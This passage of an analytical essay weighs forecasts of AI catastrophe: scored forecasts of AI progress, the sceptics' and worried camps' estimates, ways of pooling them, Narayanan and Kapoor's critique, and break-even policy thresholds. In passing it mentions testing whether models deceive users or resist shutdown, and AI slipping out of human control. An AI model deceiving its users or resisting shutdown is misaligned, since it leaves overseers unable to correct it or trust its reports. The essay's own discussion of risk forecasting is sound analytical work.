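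AI models have a much better record on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on them, and that general models are about six months behind. He says researchers still need to learn how this performance declines on less traditional questions, including conditional ones. Questions about catastrophe are among the least traditional. Kauk's models also had no web access and answered a single prompt, so a dedicated forecasting system might produce a much better estimate than their 10%.

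The Delphi panel has no record yet, but most of its 24 estimates should be easy enough to check by the end of 2030. It gave 18 types of risk at least a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome, which implies at least 1.8 such outcomes on average. If none occur, that will be moderate evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, provided that governments carried on as usual.

### Where the disagreement lies

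An AI catastrophe takes at least two steps. Somebody has to build AI capable of causing one, and that AI then has to cause it, by itself or through the people using it. The 2023 follow-up to the tournament covered something close to both steps. The sceptics and the worried camp gave similar probabilities for very capable AI by 2100 (90% and 88%), but very different ones for existential catastrophe by then (0.12% and 20%).

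Dividing each camp's figure for catastrophe by its figure for capability gives a rough chance of catastrophe if AI becomes that capable, which is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried camp. The whole 167-fold gap between the camps therefore comes from the step from capability to catastrophe. In the nuclear forecasts, the escalation step accounted for 55% to 74% of the gap between Tegmark and the other forecasters. The AI calculation is rough because a catastrophe could come before AI becomes that capable, and because the two camps expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world at very different dates.

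The AI estimates have the same structure as the nuclear ones. Forecasters can score predictions of AI capability, like predictions of first nuclear use, by checking whether the event happened. The step from capability to catastrophe resembles the step from first use to escalation, which nobody could score because no nuclear weapon was used. AI capability is much easier to score than first use was, because forecasters can check dozens of AI results every year, many of them "yes", while the nuclear question produced one answer in each period, always "no".

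### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. Many of the numbers come from a panel of forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
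| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
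| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution in September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most people about both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by December 2027. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

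He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much improvement as a later rise from 10% to 20%, but he had expected the later rise to be more like 10% to 12%.

"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. That group was also fairly close on computer use and software repair, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. Todd's misses are also not independent, since one general acceleration could have caused most of them.

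Forecasts can also err in the other direction. Todd thinks his $225 billion forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. When Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer, many of the ranges did not overlap. On one question about programming contests, at most half of the readers could be right, whatever happened. He concluded that almost everyone was overconfident, whether they expected rapid progress or not.

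Todd's scoring weakens the case for low estimates of AI catastrophe that assume slow progress. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future only by 2450, which left centuries to prepare. Many superforecasters in the tournament assumed the future would look much like the past. Anyone who gave a low estimate for these reasons should now raise it.

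It is less obvious how far to raise it. When the tournament's superforecasters were told to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose about fourfold, to 1%. That is a large correction, but their estimate is still well below Hubinger's.

Other low estimates are almost unaffected, because they rest on beliefs that mathematics test scores can't confirm or refute. Someone may expect very capable AI soon but believe that its makers will be able to control it, or that early accidents will frighten governments into acting in time. They may also think that killing everyone is extremely hard, even for a hostile and intelligent machine. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or the wider economy by now. That gives some support to the view that powerful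 technology takes a long time to change the world.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is a harder case. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that AI has proved important results but doubts that it can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without human direction. He argues that improving components under supervision is as far from self-sustaining improvement as making the molecules of life is from making a living cell. He wrote after the breakthroughs that surprised Todd, so they do not refute him, but his position still depends on a limit to what AI can do. Future results could count against that position, but they would hardly bear on the belief that a very capable AI would be safe.

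The results do not show that the high estimates are right either. Nearly everyone who expects a catastrophe also expected rapid progress, so the scoring should increase our trust in that part of their argument. But someone who was right about mathematics tests could still be badly wrong about whether AI will resist human control.

### A changing technology without a track record

The nuclear forecasters at least had 77 years without nuclear use to start from. The weapons had changed, but a missile on alert in 2022 posed much the same danger as one in 1972, and the same governments controlled most of the weapons. Each year without nuclear use was therefore some evidence about the next.

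The years without an AI catastrophe are almost no evidence about how likely one is. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. If that is right, counting the years since ChatGPT as safe years would be like counting the years before 1945 as years without nuclear war. Laplace's rule doesn't help, because with no trials it gives 50%, which is just its starting assumption.

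The constant-risk formula also fits AI poorly. Forecasters who worry about AI generally expect the danger to come with particular advances, so the risk could be tiny this year and large in the year companies hand research over to AI. Yearly rates are still useful for comparing forecasts with different time spans, but readers shouldn't treat Hubinger's 1% a year as a prediction for 2027.

AI is easier to study than nuclear war in one respect. Researchers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times and count how often it deceives its users or resists being shut down, but they cannot rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also have a growing record of smaller harms in the AI Incident Database, which holds more than 1,600 incidents, according to Shendruk, including scams and a child struck by a self-driving car. Forecasters can use both kinds of evidence to revise their estimates for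 the early stages of a catastrophe. But the evidence goes out of date quickly, since a test of this year's model may be a poor guide to how a much stronger one would behave, and the worst incidents so far have been far smaller than an extinction.

The final step will be hard to score even after the deadlines pass. If AI kills everyone by 2036, nobody will be alive to score Hubinger's forecast. If it doesn't, and we started out trusting him and a rival who said 0.1% equally, our trust in him should fall only from 50% to 47%. It should fall even less if governments slowed AI down because of such warnings, for the same reason that the absence of a nuclear strike at Kherson was weak evidence about the 50% estimate.

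### Turning two camps into one number

A government that wants a single figure might combine the worried camp's 20% with the sceptics' 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. This sixfold difference comes entirely from the choice of formula.

The choice depends on why the two estimates differ. Suppose a regulator asks twenty engineers how likely a safeguard is to fail. They have the same drawings and use the same reasoning, but each makes a few random errors when multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Those errors are as likely to double an answer as to halve it, so the geometric mean tends to cancel them out. An ordinary average would give too much weight to the engineers who erred upwards.

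Unlike those engineers, the two AI camps still had different views of the world after eight weeks of argument. If each view has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of catastrophe is 10.1%, and anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it should use that number.

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* estimates the risk at 1.6%, which is close to 1.7% only by coincidence. He treats each step towards an AI catastrophe as uncertain over several orders of magnitude and summarises the results with a geometric mean. He thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%, and that ordinary averages mislead because a few very dangerous possibilities dominate them. This is a sensible way to describe the most likely world. But precautions would do the most good in those few dangerous cases, so a decision-maker who leaves them out will spend too little.

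The ordinary average also has a weakness, because giving the two camps equal weight is only an assumption. Someone who gives the sceptics nine times as much weight as the worried camp should estimate 2.1%. At 99 times as much weight, the estimate is 0.32%, still more than double the sceptics' own. High estimates therefore raise the average considerably even when they get little weight, and anybody could raise it by announcing an extreme number. The weights should depend on evidence such as past accuracy, but that evidence is missing for the step on which the camps disagree.

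### The case against using the numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to estimating the probability of AI catastrophe at all. In 2024 they argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these estimates are speculation presented as measurement.

They start from the premise that a government should be able to justify its restrictions to people who disagree. A probability used to support a restriction therefore needs grounds that a sceptic could check. Most people would accept this as an ideal, but governments often cannot meet it. American officials in 2022 had to decide which weapons to send Ukraine, and any decision implied some view of the nuclear risk. Leaving AI unrestricted is also a policy that needs justification, and "the risk is negligible" is as unproven an estimate as 10%.

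They then say that a well-founded probability could come from a count of similar cases, as in insurance, or from a reliable theory, such as the physics that predicts whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. AI catastrophe has neither, since no past event is similar enough and no theory describes how societies and intelligent machines will behave. This is the strongest part of the argument, and the sceptics and the worried camp illustrate it, since they started from quite different parts of history.

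Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) replies that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstand the basics of Bayesian reasoning. Baum gave Podvig the same reply about nuclear war, and it has the same limits here. It shows that a person can coherently believe an AI catastrophe is 10% likely without any past cases to count, but the government still needs a reason to adopt that person's belief over someone else's.

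The third premise is that judgment alone cannot supply the reason. Forecasters earn trust through their records, and nobody has a record on extinction. In a passage that Shendruk quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the forecasters have no special knowledge that makes "their hunches more credible than yours or ours or anyone else’s". This is hard to dispute for the final step of the forecast, but it goes too far as a claim about the whole forecast, because part of any estimate concerns capability, and people's records on capability differ a great deal. In the tournament, both specialists and superforecasters also did far better than educated members of the public on the questions that resolved.

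Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates, because worried people are more likely to study the subject and because a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million scores only slightly worse for it. Both points are fair, but there are also reasons to expect underestimates. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen gets excellent scores until something dramatic happens, and in Todd's comparison the forecasters with the best general records underestimated AI progress the most.

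Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from these premises that governments should prefer policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The premises support only the first part. If nobody knows the probability, nobody knows that it is negligible, so requiring every policy to help even at zero risk would rule out any policy that the lowest estimate doesn't justify. The advice to look for policies that work across the range is much better, and sceptics and pessimists can both follow it.

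### Choices that hold across the range

To find such policies, we can work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for each policy to be worthwhile:

break-even probability = cost of the policy / (share of the risk it removes × loss in a catastrophe)

Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people alive today, but would also delay new medicines. If 5 million patients died because of the delay, the break-even probability of the AI catastrophe would be 5 million / (0.1 × 8 billion), or about 0.6%. The table shows who should support the rule for different numbers of deaths from the delay, counting only people alive now.

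| Lives lost through delay | Break-even probability | Sceptics (0.12%) | Geometric mean (1.7%) | Ordinary average (10.1%) | Worried camp (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.06% | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| 5 million | 0.6% | Oppose | Support | Support | Support |
| 50 million | 6% | Oppose | Oppose | Support | Support |
| 200 million | 25% | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

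At the smallest and largest losses of life, the government can decide without knowing which camp is right. At 5 million lives, it has to decide whether to trust the sceptics completely, but the pooling rule makes no difference. The choice between 1.7% and 10.1% determines the decision only at 50 million. A government could therefore sort its options this way before spending months arguing about the probability.

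The method still depends partly on judgment, because the claim that a rule removes a tenth of the risk is itself a forecast about the step nobody can score. If the rule removed only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability in the first row would rise to 0.6%, and the sceptics would no longer support the rule.

Policies that keep options open are good candidates because they require relatively small sacrifices now and leave the decision about larger ones until there is more evidence. For example, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. The employees did not have to agree on a probability to sign, since the statement refers only to "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people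 could understand or control it.

Tools for slowing AI down would be more valuable if researchers could learn something useful before the decision to use them, such as whether stronger models resist being shut down. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% might still support developing these tools, but might also fear that a government would use them too readily and cause the kind of delay that leads to 50 million deaths.
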